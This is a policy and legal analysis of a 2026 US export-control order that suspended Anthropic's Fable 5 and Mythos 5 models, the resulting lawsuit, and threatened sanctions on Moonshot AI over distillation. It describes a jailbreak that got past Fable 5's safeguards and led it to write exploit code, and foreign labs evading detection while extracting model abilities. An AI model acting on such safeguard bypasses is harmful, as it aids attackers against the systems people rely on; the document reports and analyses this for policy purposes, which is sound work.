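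In their first call on 12 June, officials gave no details and asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, according to a source close to the company in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It was signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and took effect immediately. It was an is-informed letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department that a company needs a licence for a given export.

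HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* gives the fullest description of the order's terms. Anthropic needed a licence to send either model out of the United States, to move it between or within foreign countries, or to release it to a foreign person on American soil. The company could apply for one through the department's ordinary online portal. The requirement would last until Commerce revised or rescinded it in another letter. Commerce also threatened criminal charges in the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

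### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The R Street Institute observed that people typically open an account with an email address and a registration form that does not ask for their nationality. Location is a poor substitute because a virtual private network can disguise it and because the letter also covered foreigners inside the United States. Even a passport would not have been enough, because export rules treat lawful permanent residents like citizens, so Anthropic would have needed to know each user's immigration status. Staff of several nationalities may also use the same business account.

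Anthropic might have built such a check with a few months' notice. It got no notice, and a mistake could have led to prosecution, so shutting down completely was the only safe way to comply.

The letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born, and argues that the ban locked most engineers out of their own models. That probably overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents. But a ban on foreign staff could still exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government, as *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) warned.

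Allied governments also lost access. The UK's AI Security Institute had been testing the models when Anthropic shut them down, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* adds that many allies were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

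Access to Mythos 5 was easier to restore because its users were a small number of known organisations. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. A list of approved users could not work for Fable 5, which Anthropic had offered to hundreds of millions of people.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

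Anthropic and administration officials agree that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). They disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was and how Anthropic responded.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's side in the days after the letter. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks compared the result of the jailbreak to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had led to the controls. Fox Business also reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities, and that the government had told Anthropic the launch would be the first test of the new executive order.

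Anthropic described something much milder in its statement of 12 June. The company said the technique essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

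Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June. Amazon's report included one case in which Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit.

Anthropic's first statement left out the exploit, which made the finding sound more harmless than its later account did. But the comparison with weaker models is the most specific evidence either side has published, and the government has released nothing to rebut it. If those models could write the same code, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep that code from attackers. However, the comparison comes from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from it, and covers only the tasks in Amazon's report, so it cannot show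 that the same technique would have failed on more dangerous tasks.

The jailbreak also does not explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and went only to trusted partners. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists two other explanations that were circulating. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. The other is that the administration was continuing its dispute with Anthropic over the Pentagon's use of Claude.

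Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, answered questions about the letter at a House hearing in July. He testified that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the case for the shutdown is harder to understand.

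### The legal basis of the letter

Before the Anthropic order, Commerce had used is-informed letters fairly regularly to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before issuing a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letters let the department skip the months of public notice and comment that a regulation normally requires. Kessler testified that they also do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The letter to Anthropic was new in its breadth, as it applied to every foreign person in the world.

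The letter cited two provisions, and neither fits such a broad order well. The first, section 744.22 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that a model with strong hacking abilities could pose such a risk. But the letter also applied to a Canadian accountant, and it did not explain what military-intelligence use the department feared. Government lawyers could argue that any foreign customer might pass access on to a hostile service, but that argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost any useful online tool.

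The second provision, section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, has no such tie to military intelligence. It is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before the department identifies a technology for control (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, Members of Congress, 2026). Kessler later answered that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary, but he was describing the usual practice for is-informed letters, which does not settle what section 4817 requires.

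Commerce also had to show that the models were something it could control. The 2018 act defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter never identified that item. A model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy, are the easiest part to treat as technology, and Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export law.

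However, ordinary customers never receive the weights, which stay on the servers that run the model. A control on weights would therefore have applied to some of Anthropic's foreign engineers but not to its users.

### Whether answering a prompt releases technology

For users inside the United States, Commerce relied on the concept of a deemed export. Its regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, an engineer in the United States who shows a chip design to a visiting colleague from Beijing may have exported it to China. Commerce's position therefore depends on what counts as a "release".

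Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is probably not an export. In a 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not enough, because it does not reveal the technology. Fable 5's users send questions and receive answers, but they never see its weights, design or source code. The bureau had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and the bureau still had them on its website in June 2026.

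The first of Commerce's two plausible replies concerns distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extracted abilities from its models by asking them huge numbers of questions. The government could argue that if enough answers can reproduce much of a model, access to the answers amounts to access to the technology. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to recovering source code from object code, which is possible but slow and imperfect. But Commerce's rules exclude object code from deemed exports, which makes it hard to treat an equally laborious kind of extraction as a release.

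Rozenshtein raised the other reply, that a single answer could be controlled technology. Instructions for building a hacking tool might be information necessary to develop an item that Commerce already controls, and the model plainly releases an answer when it sends one to a user. This argument is better, but it supports a much smaller order. Commerce could have required Anthropic to stop Fable 5 from giving foreigners certain kinds of answer, which the classifiers were already meant to do. The letter instead covered the models as a whole, including any recipe or legal memo they might write.

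Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could also have invoked an exclusion for widely disseminated software. That argument looks weak because Anthropic had let the public use Fable 5 without giving anyone a copy.

Under the rules at the time, Commerce probably had authority over foreign access to the weights and perhaps over some dangerous answers. Its claim to control ordinary use is doubtful. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the government had at least a plausible legal framework. He added that a ban on all access would depend on showing that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

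### The abandoned rule and the unfinished bill

The Biden administration had tried to deal with part of this problem in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have added model weights to Commerce's control list, which sets out which items need a licence for which destinations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "stifled American innovation", and stopped enforcing it.

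That left Commerce without a list entry for AI models when it wanted to control one 13 months later, so it had to use a letter to a single company instead. The rule also weakens the department's reading of "export", because even officials who wanted broad controls on AI limited the rule to weights and did not try to cover online use of a model. If the rule had still been in force, it might have helped the government keep Fable 5's weights from foreign engineers, but it would have done little to control customers' use of the model.

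In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce regulate how foreigners use the internet to access technology already subject to export controls. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Critics of the letter ask why the House would pass such a bill if Commerce already had the power. The government could reply that legislators often act to remove doubt, and courts usually give little weight to a bill that has not become law. Even under the bill, Commerce would still have to show that Fable 5 was subject to export controls.

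### Why IEEPA would have been a doubtful substitute

Under IEEPA, the government would not have needed the argument about releases, because that law also covers transactions. A foreign customer's subscription would probably have counted as the foreign interest that IEEPA requires, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services.

The Berman Amendment, which has no equivalent in the export statute, would have let Fable 5's users raise the argument that defeated the TikTok bans. Their case would have been harder to win than that of TikTok's users, because it is unsettled whether a chatbot's private answers count as informational materials.

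The government would also have needed a suitable emergency. Harvard Law Review finds the one declared in 2019 over communications technology a poor match. Trump declared it to keep foreign adversaries' products out of the United States, not to stop an American company from serving customers in Canada or Britain. He could have declared a new emergency that day, but he would have had to publish the order and report his reasons to Congress. The Treasury office that administers sanctions has no direct equivalent of a private letter imposing a licence requirement on one company. Export law let Lutnick act just as quickly without disclosing his reasons.

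### Legion LegalTech and the withdrawal of the controls

Legion LegalTech, one of Anthropic's customers, sued over the letter, though Anthropic itself did not. The company, based in San Jose, California, had built its drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside and said it would also seek a preliminary injunction. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because competitors would move ahead while its developers waited.

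Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion also relied on IEEPA's protection for informational materials. Commerce's letter did not cite IEEPA, so this was an odd choice unless Legion wanted to stop the government from invoking the act later. Legion's best argument was probably that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statute. Congress exempted most decisions under that statute from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on judicial review, so a challenger generally has to show that the department acted entirely outside its powers.

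Three days after Legion sued, Commerce began to ease the controls. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick restored the approved organisations' access to Mythos 5, explaining that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and had promised to work with the government on standards and releases. He reserved the right to change the list of organisations at any time (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing the bureau's evaluation of the risk that they would fall into the wrong hands (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

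By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Steptoe described these promises as conditions of Fable 5's return. Commerce published no rule applying them to anyone else.

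No court appears to have ruled on Legion's claims by early December. The withdrawal ended the harm that an injunction would have stopped, and it let the government argue that the case was moot. Legion could reply, as the Tornado Cash users successfully did, that the government remained free to impose the same restrictions again, since Lutnick had not promised otherwise. But the Tornado Cash users had already won on appeal, while Legion had not had a hearing.

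The speed of events made judicial review difficult. Judges had been able to block the TikTok and WeChat bans before they took effect, but an is-informed letter leaves no time for that. Legion filed a complaint after 11 days, and Fable 5 was available again eight days later. Commerce so kept its untested claim that it can control who uses an American model online, much as it had kept its power over encryption software.

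### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, on the day Commerce partly restored Mythos 5. It had shown the model to the government beforehand. At the government's request, it limited access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step, and Axios reported that the company considered such reviews unsustainable. On 8 July, 12 days after the limited release, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

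No licence requirement appears to have applied to GPT-5.6, and OpenAI could have refused. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this freedom means little because officials decide what tests a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it, and every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank often criticises the administration, but the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, reached a similar conclusion, calling the June letter the preclearance system that Trump's order had disclaimed.

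Kessler's testimony supports this reading better than anything his critics have written, because it makes the review process hard to call voluntary. When a member of Congress asked Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, he replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the path in the executive order.

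It is less clear whether the administration has built a lasting system. The public evidence is mainly one ban and one delayed release, both within a month. A licensing law would normally specify which models it covered, how long a decision could take and where companies could appeal. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but was still keeping it secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) discussed it in Lawfare. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, whose testing the June letter interrupted.

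There is no sign that the government had published the framework by early December. Commerce had not reimposed the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it had not given up the power it claimed when it imposed them. Developers therefore have to guess when it might use that power again. A company that has the resources to stay on good terms with several agencies will find this easier than a small one.

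### The case for acting quickly

The best defence of the letter is that no other power would have worked as fast. The agencies had until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework, an ordinary regulation takes months, and Congress had passed no law on dangerous models. If Amazon had found a way to make a public chatbot hack like an expert, the government could not sensibly wait for any of these. Graylin and Rosenwasser oppose export controls on AI models, but they accept that failed safeguards could give a hostile group real advantages against banks and infrastructure. Anthropic also agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and conceded that someone would probably find a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of Fable 5's hacking abilities.

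The controls may also have produced results. Anthropic had a better classifier within 18 days, and Commerce lifted the controls once the government was satisfied. The two sides' accounts conflict on whether Anthropic would have made the same fix without a shutdown.

But export law was an odd way to address this danger, which has little to do with nationality. The letter worked as a safety measure only because Anthropic could not identify its foreign users and so could not comply with it as written. If it had been able to, it could have kept serving Americans, including American criminals, a model that Sacks had compared to a weapon, and any of them could have passed its answers to someone abroad.

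Urgency also does not explain the lack of a standard, because Commerce could have acted on 12 June and published its reasons a week later. The House members asked whether other models had the same abilities and whether the department had tested them the same way. By mid-July Kessler was still telling Congress only that he expected the government to develop more rules. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote to Lutnick, urging him to lift the restrictions and backing Anthropic's view that the threat was overstated.

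Two proposals would make a future decision easier to predict. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could use a temporary category on its control list to publish the technical thresholds that concern it. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale for jailbreaks, which would score:

- how far the technique takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort an attacker needs to use it
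- how easily other people could find it

According to Anthropic, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on at least the first of these. The companies writing the scale would also be subject to it, so the government would need to test it before relying on it.

### Retaliation and trust abroad

Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its fight with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the letter as proof that he had been right to drop the company, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. But allies of the administration denied any link, and two weeks later officials also asked OpenAI, which had no such quarrel, to hold back GPT-5.6. A government trying to punish Anthropic would also have had little reason to restore its models so soon. The public record does not settle the question. Published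 criteria would have made the suspicion easier to test, because outsiders could have checked whether Fable 5 met them and GPT-5.5 did not.

The episode also damaged foreign customers' confidence in American AI. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others' technology can be "unplugged overnight". According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the day after the shutdown and promised its users access without borders. A Japanese developer advertised its model as free from the risk of export controls. Building a model takes far longer than a day, so the letter can have influenced only the timing and marketing of these releases. Neither release shows how many customers left. But a foreign hospital or bank that had built its systems on Fable 5 had a practical reason to keep a downloaded model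 in reserve, even after Commerce withdrew the controls.

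## Threatened sanctions on Moonshot AI and liability without fault

In July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, of copying abilities from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 into its own model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. By early December there was no sign that he had imposed any. Sanctions on a foreign developer are among the easier emergency AI measures to defend in court. But they would also bind American companies that use the developer's models, and under IEEPA those companies can owe penalties for breaches they did not know about.

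### The accusation

Moonshot, based in Beijing, released Kimi K3 in mid-July. The open-weight model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its coding and reasoning results drew comparisons with the best American models. On 21 July Bessent told Fox Business that the government would examine Chinese open-weight models for stolen technology. He said the United States had "the ability to sanction them because of this theft", according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). A day earlier Axios reported that officials were considering a ban on all Chinese open models, though the administration distanced itself from that report.

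Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, named Moonshot the next day in a post on X. He wrote that the company had distilled Fable to build K3, using a "sophisticated internal platform" that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he also said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US rules bar from sale to Chinese companies, and had used more of them in Thailand.

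Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's answers had gone into K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot had enough time to use them. Fable was open to the public for three days in June and again from 1 July, so Moonshot had access to it for less than three weeks before releasing K3. That is too short to train a model of that size from scratch, but it may be long enough to improve a nearly finished one, because developers often use distilled answers late in training.

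The evidence of earlier distillation is better. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already described large campaigns against their models and blamed companies including Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax. In a memorandum of 23 April, the White House also blamed foreign groups, mainly in China, for "industrial-scale" distillation. But Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, accepts that the public record does not show how much any one laboratory depends on distillation. Most of that record comes from the laboratories' American competitors.

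Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on the day of the accusation. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House's account, according to *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026). China Daily, a state newspaper, covered the sanctions threat within a week in *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

Bessent could use at least two existing legal bases. The 2015 order on foreign cyberattacks, which the Treasury used against Tornado Cash, also covers large thefts of trade secrets by computer for commercial advantage. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of January 2023 requires sanctions on foreigners who knowingly take part in significant thefts of American trade secrets. Under either, the government would have to say which trade secret Moonshot took. That would be difficult for the model's answers, which Anthropic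 sends to any paying customer, but easier for reasoning steps that a developer hides from its users. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), the April memorandum described the laws on trade secrets and computer fraud as inadequate for distillation on this scale.

### Action on chips instead

People in the industry worried through the late summer that the Commerce Department would put Chinese developers on the Entity List, its list of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods, software and technology. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reported on 15 October that the department had listed none of them over distillation. A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the department to list them.

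A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences intended to keep Chinese companies from using large amounts of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Later that month the department added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List because they might divert such chips to forbidden users. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) names the seven, and Moonshot is not among them. The department could take both steps under export law, without an emergency.

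These measures may already matter more to Chinese developers than the threat of sanctions. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Another Chinese laboratory, Z.ai, missed its November target for a new flagship model, partly because American companies had got better at blocking distillation. In October, for instance, Anthropic stopped users from editing the history of a conversation, which had been one way to extract a model's reasoning. Laboratories cannot avoid such delays by keeping their money out of American banks, though the accounts of delay come from unnamed people and Moonshot's is only a forecast.

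### Two bills on distillation

Members of Congress have proposed sanctions specifically for distillation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) dates from 15 April. A week later, the Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to none, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). On 5 August, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a tougher version, the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act.

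Both bills would give the executive branch 180 days to identify foreign companies that had carried out "model extraction attacks" or sold fraudulent accounts to those who did. Under the House bill as introduced, the president "may" then block the companies' property under IEEPA, and a committee of agencies would vote on whether to add later offenders to the Entity List. Under the BLADE Act, the president "shall" block their property, and Commerce "shall" put them on the Entity List within 210 days, along with any subsidiary in which they own at least half. The president could waive these measures if he certified to Congress that a waiver was in the national interest and explained why. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), describes the bill as one that would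 "authorize" sanctions, but the bill would require them unless the president issued a waiver.

Just Security prefers the House version. A president who can delay sanctions, or offer to drop them if a laboratory changes its conduct, has bargaining power that a mandatory trigger removes. The waiver in the BLADE Act would restore some of that power. So would the first stage, because sanctions would follow only if Commerce identified a company, and an administration that wanted to avoid friction with Beijing could find the evidence inconclusive.

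The definition of an attack has drawn more criticism. Under both bills it includes using a model's answers to train another model in breach of the owner's terms of service. Officials could infer that the answers were meant for training from the volume and pattern of requests, or from their timing relative to another model's development. 何 reports the objection that terms of service are private contracts, which differ between companies and often change, so an American developer could widen the scope of federal sanctions by rewriting its own terms. Critics also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each accusation, so that the public list of attackers does not depend on the claims of the companies that complained. They suggest limiting the definition to cases that involve both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, which would still cover what Kratsios alleged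 but not a foreign student who trained a small model on a few thousand chatbot answers.

Sanctions laws often let the president use IEEPA's powers without declaring an emergency. The BLADE Act directs him to act "pursuant to" IEEPA but does not mention the emergency requirement or the exemption for informational materials. A court would probably conclude that both still apply.

A third proposal would avoid sanctions and instead have a federal agency write guidance on distillation. Johnson (2026) reported it in October in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. None of the three proposals appears to have become law by early December.

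### Liability without fault

Civil penalties under IEEPA are based on strict liability, which means a person can be liable for a breach even if they didn't know of it or intend it. If a company pays a sanctioned developer because an employee misread a name, the Treasury office that administers sanctions (OFAC) can still fine the company.

Since the inflation adjustment of January 2025, the maximum civil penalty for each violation has been $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the violation was wilful. Courts have generally read "wilful" to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, even without knowing the particular regulation. A founder who hides payments by routing them through a friend's company therefore risks prison, while one who never checked the list normally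 risks only a fine.

Two other rules prolong the risk of a penalty. In April 2024 Congress extended the time limit for bringing a case from five years to ten, and lifting sanctions does not excuse earlier breaches. A payment made in 2027 could therefore lead to a penalty in 2037, even if the government had lifted its sanctions on the developer years before.

The second is the 50 percent rule. OFAC treats any company as blocked if sanctioned people or firms together own half or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself is not on a sanctions list. If Moonshot were under sanctions and owned 30 percent of a cloud company in Singapore, and another sanctioned laboratory owned 20 percent, Americans could not deal with the cloud company either. The rule does not extend to a sanctioned company's owners, so sanctions on Moonshot would not block an investor such as Alibaba. The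 rule also depends on ownership, not control, which makes it easier to apply for a lawyer with a shareholder register than for a start-up trying to find out who owns a private company in Shenzhen.

Courts do set some limits. In 2019 a federal judge in Texas cancelled a $2 million penalty against ExxonMobil for signing contracts with a Russian oil company. OFAC had not blocked the company, but its head, who signed for it, was personally under sanctions. The judge ruled that OFAC had not given fair notice that signing such contracts broke the rules. Under strict liability, the government does not have to prove what a company knew about the facts, but the rule must still be clear enough to follow.

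### Twelve payments to a sanctioned developer

OFAC's enforcement guidelines start from a "base penalty", which depends on whether the company voluntarily reported the violation before OFAC learned of it and whether the case is "egregious". OFAC judges egregiousness mainly by whether the conduct was wilful or reckless, whether managers knew, and how much it harmed the purpose of the sanctions. It expects most cases to be non-egregious.

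Suppose a US start-up pays $8,000 a month for access to a model on a Chinese developer's servers. The Treasury sanctions the developer, but nobody at the start-up notices, and it makes twelve more payments totaling $96,000. OFAC can treat each payment as a separate violation. The maximum penalty for each violation is the greater of $377,700 or twice the value of the payment. Twice the payment is $16,000 here, so the maximum is $377,700.

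| | Start-up reported it voluntarily | Start-up did not |
|---|---|---|
| Non-egregious | Half of each payment: 12 × $4,000 = **$48,000** | Amount from OFAC's schedule: 12 × $10,000 = **$120,000** |
| Egregious | Half the maximum: 12 × $188,850 = **$2,266,200** | The maximum: 12 × $377,700 = **$4,532,400** |

The schedule sorts transactions into bands, and any payment from $1,000 up to $10,000 counts as $10,000. In the worst case, an egregious one, the base penalty is 47 times what the start-up paid the developer. Much of that results from monthly billing. If the start-up had paid the same $96,000 in one annual instalment, the maximum would have been $377,700, a twelfth as much.

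OFAC then adjusts the figure. It generally takes off up to 25 per cent for a first violation, which could reduce the $120,000 to $90,000. It also generally takes off 25 to 40 per cent if a company cooperates substantially but did not come forward on its own. It can also close a case with a warning letter and no fine. A penalty in the millions is very unlikely here, because this was an honest oversight by a small company. It would be much more plausible if the founder had received an email about the sanctions in the second month and carried on paying.

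If the start-up's bank blocks one of the payments and reports it to OFAC, as banks must, the start-up generally cannot claim the discount for disclosing that payment voluntarily.

OFAC's settlements with large technology companies have been far below the maximum penalty. In April 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay OFAC about $3 million for 1,339 apparent violations, most of them involving sanctioned Russian companies or people in Crimea. The maximum was more than $400 million. Microsoft had reported the violations itself, and OFAC considered them non-egregious. Despite Microsoft's legal resources, its screening had missed some names written in Cyrillic and had not reliably identified subsidiaries of sanctioned companies under the 50 percent rule.

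### When the weights are free

The start-up in the example had a supplier it could look up, but many American users of Chinese models download the weights for free and so have no contract with the developer. Sanctions would affect these users differently than an Entity List designation would, although people often mention the two together.

Blocking sanctions forbid Americans to deal in the developer's property, or to provide money, goods or services to it or receive them from it. The Entity List restricts only what the developer can receive. Bot Mutiny reports that the seven companies listed in November, for example, need a licence for every item covered by the export rules, and that officials will presume that each application should be denied. But the list does not freeze assets or stop Americans from buying or downloading what a listed company makes.

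| | If the Treasury blocked Moonshot | If Commerce put it on the Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Site that hosts the weights | Could not keep Moonshot as a customer; copies posted by others unsettled | Could generally go on hosting them |
| Cloud provider | Could not rent Moonshot computers or pay it for a model; running its own copy unsettled | Would need licences to send it controlled chips, software or technology |
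| Company that fine-tunes the model | Could not pay Moonshot or work with it; adapting its own copy unsettled | Could adapt it, but not send controlled technology back |
| Individual user | Could not pay for Moonshot's service; using an old download low risk | Could download and use it |

Z.ai is an example of the right-hand column. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise China's armed forces, which made it harder for Z.ai to get American technology. The listing did little to keep Americans from using Z.ai's technology. American sites went on hosting its models, and in November 2026 it released another, GLM-5.4.

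Several entries in the left-hand column are unsettled, partly because it is unclear, after the Tornado Cash ruling, whether published weights are still the developer's property. If they are, an American company that runs its own copy of K3 might be dealing in blocked property each day, even if it never contacts Moonshot. Just Security, which calls for the government to act, concedes that blocking sanctions would raise "hard questions" for American firms that have built products on Chinese models under permissive licences.

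Sites that host Moonshot's models would be the most exposed to liability. A site that gives Moonshot an account, stores its files and delivers them to the public is providing it with a service, even if nobody pays. Removing the account would not be enough, because other users would probably have posted copies and altered versions by then. The site would have to decide whether a model that an American student had fine-tuned from K3 still contained a sanctioned company's property.

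Cloud providers face a similar question about the copies they run for customers, but they have more money at stake and more payments that could count as violations. A fine-tuner with an old copy is in a better position if it doesn't take paid support from Moonshot, send improvements back or sign a new licence. A person who runs a downloaded model at home has little to worry about in practice, since OFAC would struggle to find out and has higher priorities for its staff.

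The Berman Amendment, IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, would protect the model weights most. Published weights are finished, and everyone gets the same file, so they fit the exemption better than a chatbot's private answers do, even under the Treasury's narrow rules. The government would probably repeat its argument from the bulk-data rule that technical data are not exempt, and no court has decided whether the exemption covers weights.

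The exemption would give much less protection to the businesses around them. The same Treasury rules exclude marketing services and the "alteration or enhancement" of informational materials from the exemption, so a fine-tuner that adapted K3 together with Moonshot, or a consultant that promoted it, could not count on protection. Paying to use a model on Moonshot's servers is buying a service, so the start-up that made twelve payments would have a weak claim that it was importing information. The Entity List has no such exemption, but it does not restrict downloads.

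### Refusing lawful business

A company that is unsure whether a customer or product is lawful can compare the listed penalties with the profit at stake. The profit on one small account will never cover a fine of several hundred thousand dollars, so the cautious choice is to close the account, as technology companies have often done.

In December 2018 the messaging company Slack closed the accounts of people it associated with Iran. Some lived in Canada or other countries where Slack could lawfully serve them, and had merely opened the app while visiting Iran. Slack apologised and acknowledged that it had cut off lawful customers by mistake, which makes this a clear case of over-compliance.

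GitHub, the code-hosting site, is a more complicated case. In July 2019 it restricted private projects and paid accounts for users in Iran, Syria and Crimea, but left public projects open. Some users lost access to their work without warning. GitHub said US law gave it no choice, and it was probably right about much of this, since it later asked OFAC for a licence to serve Iranian developers fully and received one in January 2021. But it identified users partly by their internet addresses, and people outside the restricted places complained that it had restricted them too. The licence also came about a year and a half after the restrictions, and a smaller site might not have applied for one.

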